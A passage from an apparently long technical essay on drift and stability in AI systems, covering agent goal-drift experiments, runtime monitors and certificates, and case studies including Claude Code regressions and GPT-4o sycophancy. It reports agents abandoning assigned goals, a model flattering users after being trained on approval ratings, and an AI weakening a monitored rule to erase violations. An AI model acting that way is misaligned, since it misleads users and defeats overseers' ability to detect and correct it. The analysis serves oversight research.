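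Most of the slopes are close to −1, steeper than a random walk of this length would typically give. A slope of −1 means that the next reading does not depend on the last one, as when readings scatter independently around some level. That level may itself be moving. If it climbed by 0.5 a turn, and the readings scattered around it with a standard deviation of 4 (about the size of the residuals for LLaMA-3.1-70B without reminders), the regression would still give a slope close to −1. Eight turns would be too few to detect the climb, because the standard error of a fitted trend would be about 0.6 a turn.

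The paper doesn't state which task the regressions used. The equilibria of about 15 and 20 resemble the levels in the synthetic task, whereas the average on τ-bench was 5.8 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 6.9 for LLaMA-3.1-70B. The estimates therefore probably describe the rewriting task and not the customer conversations. (Another table gives much smaller values, such as a fall from 0.42 to 0.29 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, without explaining the difference.)

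The direct comparisons on τ-bench are better evidence that reminders help, because they don't depend on any assumption about equilibrium. Reminders lowered the average KL divergence by between 6% and 12% for the three models. They also raised the average rating from a second model, which scored each response for alignment with the customer's profile and goal, from between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5 to between 3.3 and 3.4. A score that stays near 2.8 out of 5 is steady but still mediocre, so steadiness is little evidence of quality.

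### Evidence that conversations and agents degrade

Other experiments have found that performance gets worse in long interactions. *Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) cites a 39% drop that Laban and colleagues reported in 2025 for multi-turn conversations. That study compared giving a task all at once with revealing it bit by bit, so the figure measures the difference between two ways of giving instructions. It does not show that performance keeps falling as a conversation continues.

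Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from the goal it was given. They put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund, with either profit or low emissions as the goal. Some agents received emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal. Others first had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily, for up to 64 steps, and then switch back.

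Drift varied greatly between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs that required a switch, some longer than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Drift also depended on how the instructions were worded. When agents had a plainly worded profit goal and faced pressure to cut emissions, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling them that profit was their only goal reduced the scores significantly.

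To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled it with examples of the agent answering in meaningless text, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents drift more because they copy their own earlier behaviour than because the context is long. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

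The evaluation's score for buying the wrong stocks covers all the money available since the evaluation began. If every quarter has the same budget, the 30th quarter can change the score by only about a thirtieth, so the curve flattens whatever the agent does. A separate score measures inaction, meaning failure to sell stocks left over from the temporary phase. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for buying stayed near zero while its score for inaction rose with the length of that phase, so a monitor that checked only purchases would have missed the inaction.

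Newer models did better in a follow-up. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, under similar pressure for 30 steps. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted.

Test conditions can produce apparent drift. Tanner filled the context of an agent called Ada with repeated bureaucratic text and then asked it a question that challenged its identity. At the start, all 50 of its answers began with "I". At 155,000 tokens they began with "This", as the underlying model's answers did without Ada's instructions. The distances between Ada's responses to different questions had also shrunk. In a later experiment with varied text, those distances did not measurably change up to 150,000 tokens, so the repetition probably caused the shrinkage. Tanner did not repeat the test of opening words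 with varied text, and the work covers only one agent.

The most dramatic figures come from Rath's *Agent Drift*, which reports that drift cut task success from 87% to 51% and more than tripled the need for human intervention. But these figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows, in which drift accelerated on average, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions. The paper sometimes describes its results as if they were observations, for example when it says that a rise in conflicts between agents "directly validates" its hypothesis about coordination.

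*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes production systems that got worse for days or weeks while standard metrics held steady. These are a practitioner's accounts without published data, so they are useful for suggesting what can go wrong but not for estimating how often it does.

| Work | Source of the data | Longest run | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongre and colleagues | Real models in scripted or simulated conversations | About 8 turns in the synthetic task | Divergence looked level; reminders helped on τ-bench |
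| Arike and colleagues | Real models in a simulated market | More than 100,000 tokens | All four models drifted to some degree |
| Menon and colleagues | Real models in a simulated market and hospital | 45 steps without a disturbance | Most newer models stayed on the goal |
| Tanner | One real agent with artificial filler | 150,000 tokens with varied text | No measurable drift with varied text |
| Rath | Simulated agents | 1,847 interactions | Severe drift, as projected by the simulation |
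| Pandey | A practitioner's accounts | Weeks of production | Several failures with steady metrics |

The measured results do not contradict each other. Whether an agent drifts depends on the model, the pressure on it and the examples in its context. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens over months.

Rath intends the Agent Stability Index for production use, but its design would hide some of the drift that the paper warns about. One of its measures compares how often an agent uses each tool between sliding windows, so it can miss slow drift, as a rolling baseline can. If each window is 98% similar to the one before, and the small differences all go in the same direction, similarity to the original behaviour could fall to about 67% after 20 windows.

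Another problem is that the index gives little weight to the rate of human intervention, which the paper calls the ultimate indicator of drift. That rate counts for a third of a category with a weight of 0.20. Suppose the index starts at 0.94, as it did in several of the simulated groups, and people then have to override every decision. If nothing else changed, the index would fall by at most 0.067, to about 0.87, well above the alarm threshold of 0.75. The alarm also requires three consecutive low windows, which would take 150 interactions if the windows do not overlap, but the median workflow in the simulation had only 127.

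### Rising variance as an early warning

A system that is about to lose its stability often recovers more and more slowly. In the model above, this slowing appears as a rise towards 1 in φ, which equals the autocorrelation (the correlation between one reading and the next). The variance, σ²/(1 − φ²), rises too. Ecosystem and climate researchers use both as early-warning signals of a tipping point, where a small further change in conditions makes the system leave its current state.

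The cubic system from the second section, x(t+1) = 0.5x + x³ plus a constant push, has a tipping point at a push of about 0.1361. Below that, the system settles at a resting point, and small displacements from it shrink at each step to a fraction φ = 0.5 + 3x² of their size. Above it, the resting point no longer exists and x grows without limit.

| Push | Resting point | φ near the resting point | Standard deviation of small fluctuations, in units of σ |
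|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 1.31 |
| 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.83 |
| 0.135 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 2.70 |
| 0.136 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 5.03 |

A rise in φ is hard to detect until the system is close to tipping. When the push reaches 0.10, almost three quarters of the way to the tipping point at 0.1361, φ has risen by only 0.15. If an operator estimates φ from 60 readings before the push and 60 after it, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.15. The rise becomes fairly clear at a push of 0.13, which is 95% of the way to the tipping point. Noise can tip the system before the push reaches 0.1361.

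These signals can also fail. A sudden event gives no warning, because the system doesn't slow down beforehand. In the refund example, no one could have predicted the company's policy change from the customer-service model's earlier behaviour. Slow drift without a tipping point may give no warning either, since φ can stay constant. And if the instability is in a part of the state that the metric doesn't depend on, the metric's variance and autocorrelation don't change.

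Sometimes the variance falls instead. In the earlier example of a Gaussian that learns from its own samples, the variance typically shrinks, so an operator who watched only for rising variance would conclude that the loop was becoming safer.

False alarms are also possible. If the surroundings become twice as noisy, the standard deviation doubles even though the restoring force is unchanged. The autocorrelation stays the same, so it helps to check both. But an ordinary trend within the window raises both, and an analyst has to remove it before interpreting either. Even a real rise in φ shows only that recovery has slowed, and a system can slow down without ever reaching a tipping point.

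### Disturbing the system and timing its recovery

An operator who can disturb the system doesn't have to wait for an informative record. They can displace the system by a known amount, stop interfering, and measure how much of the displacement remains at each later step. If the target is known and the displacement is 50σ, the next 60 readings give an estimate of φ with a standard error of about 0.004. That is small enough to tell 0.98 from 1 with some confidence, whereas the standard error from 60 undisturbed readings was 0.026.

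Large displacements may be unsafe or change how the system works, so a team can instead repeat a smaller one many times and average the results. With software, the team can also run two copies with the same inputs and random seeds, disturb one, and track the difference between them, which is rarely possible with physical systems. In the linear model, the shared noise cancels exactly, and the difference shrinks by a factor φ at each step. The noise cancels less completely in language models, because a single different word can change everything that follows, so the team would still need many pairs.

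Menon and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They took a 30-step trading run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its profit goal and gave the full history to another model, which continued for ten steps under the same pressure. They scored drift by the current portfolio, so an agent could bring its score back to zero by selling the wrong stocks. In a variant, GPT-4o-mini first pursued a temporary goal for 16 or 32 steps, then continued for ten more before the handover. They repeated both experiments in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first while messages and patient deaths pushed it to prioritise the most severe cases.

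| Setting before the handover | Outcome within ten steps |
|---|---|
| Trading, pressure only | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal |
| Trading, 16-step temporary goal | Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning did |
| Trading, 32-step temporary goal | Only GPT-5.1 did |
| Emergency room, pressure only | All recovered well except Qwen3-235B |
| Emergency room, temporary goal | All recovered fully except Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash |

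All of the newer models had looked almost perfectly steady in the trading task when undisturbed. After the handover, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Steadiness was no better a guide to recovery in the emergency room. Qwen3-235B had stayed on the goal under pressure but did not fully recover from the drifted history, while two models that had drifted under pressure did recover.

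Part of the problem in trading was that several agents invested new money correctly but kept their old stocks. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently when explicitly told to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Recovery therefore depends on the task and the instructions as well as the model. The trading results come from ten runs per experiment and the emergency-room results from five, and the pressure experiment in trading started from a single drifted history. Ten steps are also too few to distinguish slow recovery from none, since at φ = 0.98 a system would still have 82% of its displacement left.

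The reminders that Dongre and colleagues used show whether a correction works, not whether the system recovers without one. With a small change, their synthetic task could measure unaided recovery. The user would ask for a conversational style at one turn and withdraw the request at the next, and the researchers would count the turns until the model followed the original rules again.

The company with the customer-service model could run a similar trial on a copy of the service that answers only test customers. It could replace 20 help articles with outdated versions, leave its normal checks running, and count the outdated articles each week. If 10 remained after two weeks and 5 after four, φ would be about 0.7 a week. If all 20 remained after two months, the company would know that nothing in its process corrects this kind of fault, even if the resolution rate had stayed flat.

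A successful recovery is evidence only about disturbances of the size and kind tested. In the cubic system without a push, a team that stopped testing at 0.5 would not discover the edge at 0.707. Testing several sizes gives some warning of the edge, because displacements near it take longer to shrink. A displacement of 0.5 halves in two steps, but one of 0.70 takes seven.

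## Checking a Lyapunov condition while an AI system runs and adapts

A recovery test shows how a system responded on the day of the test. An operator who knows a Lyapunov function V for the system and can measure the system's state can also check between tests whether V is falling as the Lyapunov condition requires.

Such checks are useful because a certificate covers only the system and region that its developers verified. It can stop holding when equipment ages, someone updates the controller, or a disturbance pushes the state out of that region. A learned certificate may also have been wrong from the start if its developers tested it only on samples.

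### What a monitor does at each step

The noisy system from earlier sections loses a fifth of its displacement at each step and receives disturbances with a standard deviation of 1. If V is the squared displacement, the certificate promises that the next V will average 0.64V + 1. A monitor would repeat five operations:

1. Estimate the state. Suppose the displacement is 4.
2. Compute V, which is 16, and the promised average for the next step, which is 11.2.
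3. Measure the next state and compare. If the displacement is now 3.8, V is 14.4, or 3.2 more than promised.
4. Allow for noise. The next V has a standard deviation of about 6.6 here, so an excess of 3.2 is unremarkable, and the monitor just adds it to a running total.
5. Raise an alarm, or switch to a safe controller, if the total becomes too large to be chance.

If wear weakened the restoring force so that the system lost only a twentieth of its displacement at each step, the excess would average about 2.7, against noise of about 5.3. The total excess would be clearly distinguishable from the noise after a few dozen steps.

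Estimating the system's state is often the hardest part of the check. If V is the square of the displacement, an error of 0.3 in estimating a displacement of 4 changes V by about 2.4. If the system is not detectable from the measurements, the computed V can fall while the unmeasured part of the state diverges.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, explain why it helps to monitor the certificate as well as the behaviour. A finite record can show that V rose at a state where the certificate requires it to fall, but it can't show that the system fails to converge, because the system might still converge later. For systems in continuous time, they estimate V's rate of change from two successive readings. Without measurement noise, the error is at most proportional to the time between readings. With noisy sensors, very frequent readings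 make the estimate worse, because the same measurement error is divided by a shorter time.

### Betting against the certificate

A monitor that checks after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a kind of bet to limit false alarms. A barrier certificate is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average. If these conditions hold, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most B's starting value. B does not prove convergence, but Cao and colleagues note that their method extends to conditions of the form used above, where the next value is, on average, at most a multiple of the current one plus a constant.

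The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + stake × (change in B). With a stake of 2, a rise of 0.1 multiplies the score by 1.2 and a fall of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8. If B does not rise on average, the score does not either, whatever stakes the monitor sets in advance. The score then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 goes off falsely in at most 5% of runs, even if the monitor checks at every step.

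The monitor raises its stake when B has been rising, and gives older changes less weight so that an earlier fall doesn't hide a recent rise. For example, if B fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and then climbed to 0.4, the changes would add up to −0.1. A monitor that weighted them equally would stake nothing during the climb.

Cao and colleagues first tried a valid certificate, and no starting state had a false-alarm rate above 0.9% at this threshold. They then tested three failure cases. In the first, a disturbance that began at step 100 invalidated a previously valid certificate. In the second, a certificate learned from samples had never been valid. In the third, a pre-trained policy controlled a robot arm while the researchers injected faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands by 90° or pushing its hand with a constant force.

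| Case | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs, no intervention | Unsafe runs, stopped at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disturbance | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Certificate never valid | 47% | 43% | 23% |
| Robot arm with faults | 76% | 46% | 11% |

The first row shows that an alarm means the certificate is no longer supported, not that danger is near. In the robot tests, some alarms came too late because the arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps. Those tests also used a more sensitive setting, which raised the theoretical limit on false alarms from 10% to 27%. With a constant threshold, 22% of runs became unsafe. The arm completed about 6% of its tasks whether or not it was stopped.

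After an alarm, someone has to decide whether the system or the certificate is at fault. In their first case, Cao and colleagues retrained only the certificate, and the alarms stopped although the system behaved as before. Retraining the certificate was reasonable because no run had been unsafe, but the same step could silence a correct alarm.

Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, studies this risk when an AI system proposes changes to the rule that a monitor enforces. For example, a hospital might require staff to respond to every low-oxygen alert within a set time. An AI system that could rewrite this rule freely might remove the violations by weakening it. Lanotte's design keeps the parts of the rule that the designer has protected, and collects new evidence after the AI system proposes a revision. The revision must pass both overall and on the protected cases, because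 a good overall rate can hide failures on those cases. Even then, the result applies to the samples collected, and extending it to the future requires assuming that the process will not change.

### Looking ahead and taking over

Cao and colleagues' monitor reacts to changes that have already happened. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) instead describes a monitor that calculates, at each step, which states the system could reach within a set time and verifies the certificate only for those states. This is much less work than verifying the whole region. The monitor has to look two control intervals further ahead than the time the safe controller needs, because the check can take up to one interval.

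In a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 100 milliseconds, the check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. An offline verifier ran for two hours on one network without finishing. The monitor found violations of that network's certificate in five of 323 runs with a four-second lookahead, and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. These violations were faults in the certificate at states the satellite might reach, not collisions.

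Henzinger and colleagues say their method also applies to Lyapunov functions, though they tested it only on barrier functions. The method predicts the reachable states from the system's equations, so as equipment ages, its state could fall outside the predicted set. An operator would still need to compare the predictions with the system's actual behaviour.

An early warning is useful only if something safe can take over. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the system as long as a verified backup could still recover it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the backup be simple, verified and able to maintain or restore safety, so it does not need the learned controller's full abilities.

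The certificate in this design covers the backup, so engineers can update the learned controller without invalidating the certificate. However, the system has to switch to the backup while recovery is still possible. Suppose the cubic system from the second section describes behaviour under the backup, which recovers from displacements below 0.707. If the state estimate can be wrong by up to 0.02, the learned controller can move the state by up to 0.05 per step, and switching takes two steps, the system has to start switching at an estimated displacement of 0.587 or less. An updated controller that could move the state by 0.10 per step would lower this limit to 0.487. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls for checking detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery together after a change to the policy, monitor or backup.

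In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues used Simplex on a physical robot following a path under a learned controller. They calculated regions of attraction for different conditions in advance and combined them while the robot moved. The decision to switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

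### A shield that corrects each action

Another approach keeps the learned controller but adds a shield, which changes any action that would make V fall too slowly. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) adds such a shield to an adaptive robot controller, which adjusts its estimates of the robot's properties as it runs. A second, learned controller adds a correction to the motor torques, and a neural network provides V.

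V's rate of change depends linearly on the torques τ, so the required decrease takes the form p·τ ≤ q, where p and q depend on the current state. If the proposed torques break this condition, the shield replaces them with the closest ones that meet it:

τ_safe = τ − p·max(0, p·τ − q)/|p|².

With one motor, p = 2, q = 1 and a proposed torque of 3, the shield reduces the torque to 0.5. If p is close to zero, torque has almost no effect on V, and the formula can produce very large corrections. With p = 0.01, for example, an excess of 0.05 changes the torque by 5. If p is exactly zero, torque has no effect, so V must already be falling fast enough without it.

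Cirrincione and Fagiolini simulated a two-joint arm carrying payloads of up to 1.5 kg. With 0.4 kg, close to the middle of the range where the method worked best, the full method reduced the tracking error from 0.417 to 0.247 radians, a 41% reduction. With five times the friction, the reduction was 24%. But with no payload and normal friction, the error rose from 0.5 to 22 radians, which they trace to states where p is nearly zero. With payloads of 0.8 kg or more and normal friction, the error was 23% to 28% higher than with the adaptive controller alone.

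The shield calculates V's rate of change from a learned model of the arm. If that model is wrong by at most δ and V's slope is at most L, the calculated rate is wrong by at most Lδ. Requiring V to fall faster by this margin restores the guarantee, but only while the arm stays in the region where the limits δ and L apply. When the researchers added a margin, the tracking error with 0.4 kg was 6% worse than without any learned components.

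### Several models that adapt together

Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, tries to extend these ideas to groups of generative models that keep adapting. The concern is that an institution may approve each model separately even though the models influence one another through shared training data or reward signals.

Each agent k has a state W_k, a short list of numbers, which follows

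dW_k = [−s·W_k + g·Σⱼ A_kj·(Φ − W_j)]·dt + noise.

The self-decay rate s pulls each agent back towards its approved state at zero, g is the strength of the coupling, and Φ is a shared target. The interaction matrix A records how much each agent responds to each of the others, and every row adds up to 1. For a pattern of displacement that corresponds to an eigenvalue λ of A, the decay rate is s + gλ. If λ is negative, a large enough g makes this rate negative and the pattern grows. The critical coupling is therefore

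g* = s / |λ_min|,

where λ_min is the most negative eigenvalue. For five agents with s = 0.1:

| Network | λ_min | Critical coupling | Value in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (everyone linked to everyone) | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.404 |
| Ring (each linked to two neighbours) | −0.81 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| Star (all linked to one hub) | −1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

Nagaraj's Lyapunov function is half the sum of the squared states. For the star, it proves stability only up to a coupling of 0.08, because between 0.08 and 0.10 the function can rise for a while even though the system converges.

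The ranking depends on the number of agents. A ring of six agents has λ_min = −1, so its critical coupling is 0.10, the same as a star's.

The sign of the coupling matters more. If two agents have Φ = 0 and are displaced to +1 and −1, the second agent's displacement pushes the first further up at rate g, while self-decay pulls the first back down at rate s. If g exceeds s, they move apart without limit. In this equation each agent moves opposite to the others' displacement, although Nagaraj describes the coupling as a pull towards an average of the target and the other agents. If agents moved towards the others' average, with a term g·Σⱼ A_kj·(W_j − W_k), the system would be stable for every g. The critical coupling is relevant only if real models overcorrect for one another in this way.

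### Ten quiet monitors and one alarm

Nagaraj's ten-agent simulation has no coupling at all. Instead, a small hidden drift pushes every agent in the same direction.

| | Normal | With shared drift | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average V per agent | 0.0249 | 0.0414 | 0.0498 |
| Joint V (sum of all ten) | 0.249 | 0.414 | 0.373 |

None of the ten individual monitors raised an alarm, but the joint one did, mostly because Nagaraj set the individual thresholds at twice the normal level and the joint threshold at 1.5 times. The average V and the joint V both rose by 66%. If the individual thresholds had also been 1.5 times normal, nine of the ten agents would have exceeded theirs.

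A tighter threshold for the sum is still useful because independent noise partly cancels across agents. With K agents, the standard deviation of the summed noise grows as √K, whereas a shared drift grows as K. In this model, a single reading of one agent's V has a standard deviation of 0.018 and the drift adds 0.0175, or about one standard deviation. For ten agents, the standard deviation is 0.056 and the drift adds 0.175, or about three standard deviations. The joint monitor can therefore detect the drift sooner at the same false-alarm rate.

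Averaging over time also reduces noise. The simulation ran for 4,000 time units, long enough to determine one agent's normal average to within about 0.0009, so a rise of 0.0165 would be obvious from that agent alone.

V also doesn't depend on direction, so ten agents that move together have the same joint V as ten that move equally far in different directions. Averaging their positions before squaring would distinguish the two cases. That average would move by more than five standard deviations along the direction of the drift.

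### A check that a runaway system passes

Nagaraj shows that it would be vacuous to have a company prove each day that its system meets the Lyapunov condition at the current weights. The proof takes the expected change in V from the declared model's formula, and once the declared coefficients are in the certified range, the condition holds at every possible state, whatever weights are entered. The margin also grows with V, so the condition is easiest to meet when the system has diverged.

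For five uncoupled agents with the paper's settings, the formula gives an expected change of −0.2V + 0.025 per unit of time. Suppose the condition requires at most −0.1V + 0.025, but the real system has lost its restoring force and V grows by 20% per unit of time:

| V | Change calculated from the declared model | Highest change allowed | Change actually observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 | 0.0125 | +0.025 |
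| 1 | −0.175 | −0.075 | +0.2 |
| 100 | −19.975 | −9.975 | +20 |

In every row, the calculated change in V meets the Lyapunov condition but the observed change does not. A useful monitor therefore has to compare successive measured values of V, as Cao and colleagues do with B.

Nagaraj recommends proving once per configuration that the coupling is below the certified limit, using cryptography to keep the interaction matrix secret. The proof covers only the declared coefficients, which may differ from the real ones. For daily monitoring, Nagaraj suggests checking that V stays below its expected long-run level. But a system recovering from a shock fails this test even though V is falling, and one that has just begun to drift passes it even though V is rising. It therefore helps to check the change in V as well.

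The paper does not consistently follow its own warning. Its proposed workflow still includes a daily proof of the vacuous condition and feeds the same quantity into a CUSUM chart. That chart also adds its allowance instead of subtracting it. With the calculated change and a large enough allowance, the chart would raise alarms for a healthy system and stop raising them once V became large.

### What a real assistant would require

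Nagaraj's simulations confirm the algebra of a linear model in which all agents have the same self-decay rate, but they don't include a trained language model. Nagaraj also says W_k should not be read as a model's full set of weights, since setting all the weights to zero would destroy the model. W_k has to be a chosen summary, such as the parameters of a small add-on network or a few statistics, measured relative to an approved reference point. Whether any such summary of a real model behaves roughly linearly is untested.

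A company that wanted to use such a certificate would first have to choose this summary and show that harmful behaviour cannot grow without affecting the summary. It would then have to measure self-decay by displacing each agent while holding the others fixed, and measure the coupling and its sign by displacing one agent while the others respond. Weak coupling takes longer to measure. In a simulated probe that doubled the shared target, a monitor detected the response after 13 steps when the coupling was 0.20, but needed more than 2,000 when it was 0.05.

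Suppose the customer-service company has one agent that answers questions and another that writes help articles, and each learns from the other's output. The summary is the share of wrong answers, x₁, and the share of wrong articles, x₂. Experiments on test copies give

x₁(t+1) = 0.7·x₁(t) + 0.2·x₂(t),  x₂(t+1) = 0.4·x₁(t) + 0.7·x₂(t),

with time in weeks. Alone, each agent would lose 30% of its errors a week. Together, the slowest pattern shrinks by only 1.7% a week and takes 40 weeks to halve. If the 0.4 were really 0.5, errors would grow by 1.6% a week, so the company would have to measure the coupling precisely. In this example the agents copy each other's errors, and the dangerous pattern is the one in which both get worse together. In Nagaraj's equation, that shared pattern is the first to disappear.

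The function V = 1.41x₁ + x₂ is a suitable Lyapunov function here. Under the measured rules, it should fall by 1.7% a week. If both error rates are 10%, V is 24 percentage points and should fall by about 0.4 points over the next week. If the company grades 200 answers and 200 articles a week, its weekly estimate of V has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. Even with no other source of noise, the company would need about 16 weeks to distinguish the predicted decline from no decline, and it would have to start again whenever it changed either agent.

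## Recorded cases in which the monitored numbers looked normal

Few operators can compute a Lyapunov function for a deployed AI service, and most watch test scores, user ratings and error rates instead. Several companies and researchers have described systems whose behaviour got worse, or whose surroundings changed, while such metrics looked normal. The cases include slow drift, sudden undetected change and settling into the wrong state.

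### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the volume of certain Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google built it to predict figures that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically published two weeks later. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimates were more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu*, an analysis published in *Science* in 2014, found that the problem began much earlier, with estimates too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

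The estimates rose and fell with the seasons, as flu does, so they looked reasonable on their own. The error showed only when they were compared with the CDC's figures, which kept arriving throughout. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low each week, the chance of eight high weeks in a row is one in 256. Google's errors were not independent, since one week's error helped predict the next, so an analyst would have needed a longer run to be sure. Even so, the problem took about 18 months to become widely known. The average error of Google's estimates was 56% larger than that of a simple projection from old CDC figures.

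According to the analysis, changes to Google's own search engine may have caused the error. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. If that explanation is right, these sudden changes moved the estimates to a new level, where they stayed because nothing in the system corrected a persistent error.

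### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, many of its users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

| Change | In effect | Sessions affected | Why tests didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
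| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Those on the default setting | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| A bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Those resumed after more than an hour idle | Tests didn't reproduce these conditions |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Those using the new instructions | The first set of tests was too narrow |

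Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its evaluations and its staff's own use of the product did not initially reproduce the problems. Many staff were using a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week after the bug appeared to find and confirm the cause.

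A fault that affects only some sessions is hard to see in an average. Suppose a tenth of sessions go idle for an hour, and the bug lowers the success rate in those sessions from 80% to 70%. The overall rate falls by only one point, which is less than the 1.8-point standard deviation that chance alone produces on a test of 500 tasks. A test that never leaves a session idle wouldn't show the fault, no matter how many tasks it contained.

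The instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points on a test with a success rate near 80%, each version of the instructions would need to be tested on about 1,400 independent tasks for the drop to reach two standard errors. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number.

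User reports led Anthropic to the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes another signal from outside the company, Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. Counting how often an agent reads before it edits does not require anyone to grade its work. The count can change for harmless reasons, but it would have given Anthropic something specific to investigate.

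The bug also prevented the service from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A separate chart of how often resumed sessions failed to reuse stored input might therefore have revealed the bug sooner than a chart of answer quality.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had clearly recognised the problem from user feedback and internal signals. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about another day.

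OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations before release were generally positive. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests, and decided to release the update based on the positive results.

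The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it partly relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training reward. A model that learns to win approval by agreeing with people can therefore score well in both training and the test. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

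The failures in Claude Code and GPT-4o were both sudden: a company released a change on a known date, and behaviour became worse. The effect of the Claude Code bug did grow within a session, as the agent kept losing its earlier reasoning, but neither account describes behaviour that moved gradually away from the intended behaviour across all users. The cases are evidence that tests can miss a sudden change, but they provide little evidence about how well a company would detect a slow one.

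### Codex and a growing share of long conversations

A case from autumn 2025 is closer to slow drift. Public complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September. OpenAI's main product metrics and its staff's use of Codex showed no immediate sign of a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), published on 31 October, describes how the Codex team investigated possible causes one by one.

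The team found that a rising share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation, clears it and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Average quality can therefore fall as people's habits change, even if the model and its software stay the same. For example, if the share of sessions with compaction rises from 10% to 30%, and those sessions succeed 10 percentage points less often, overall success falls by two points. Tibo gives no figures for the real change.

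The investigation also found a smaller bug that sometimes made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so even if all of them had failed, the overall success rate would have dropped by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Users also complained that tasks took much longer, although OpenAI's latency measurements had improved. In a few sessions, the team saw the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. Retries can make a task take longer even when the response to each request is faster.

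The team also tested different versions of the Codex software, two months of changes to the model's instructions and the effect of web search, and none explained the complaints. Tibo concludes that there was no single large problem that would account for a consistent decline. The case therefore supports a modest claim about gradual change in one part of the service, and OpenAI's main metrics may have been roughly accurate for the service as a whole.

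### A verbal habit that grew over several models

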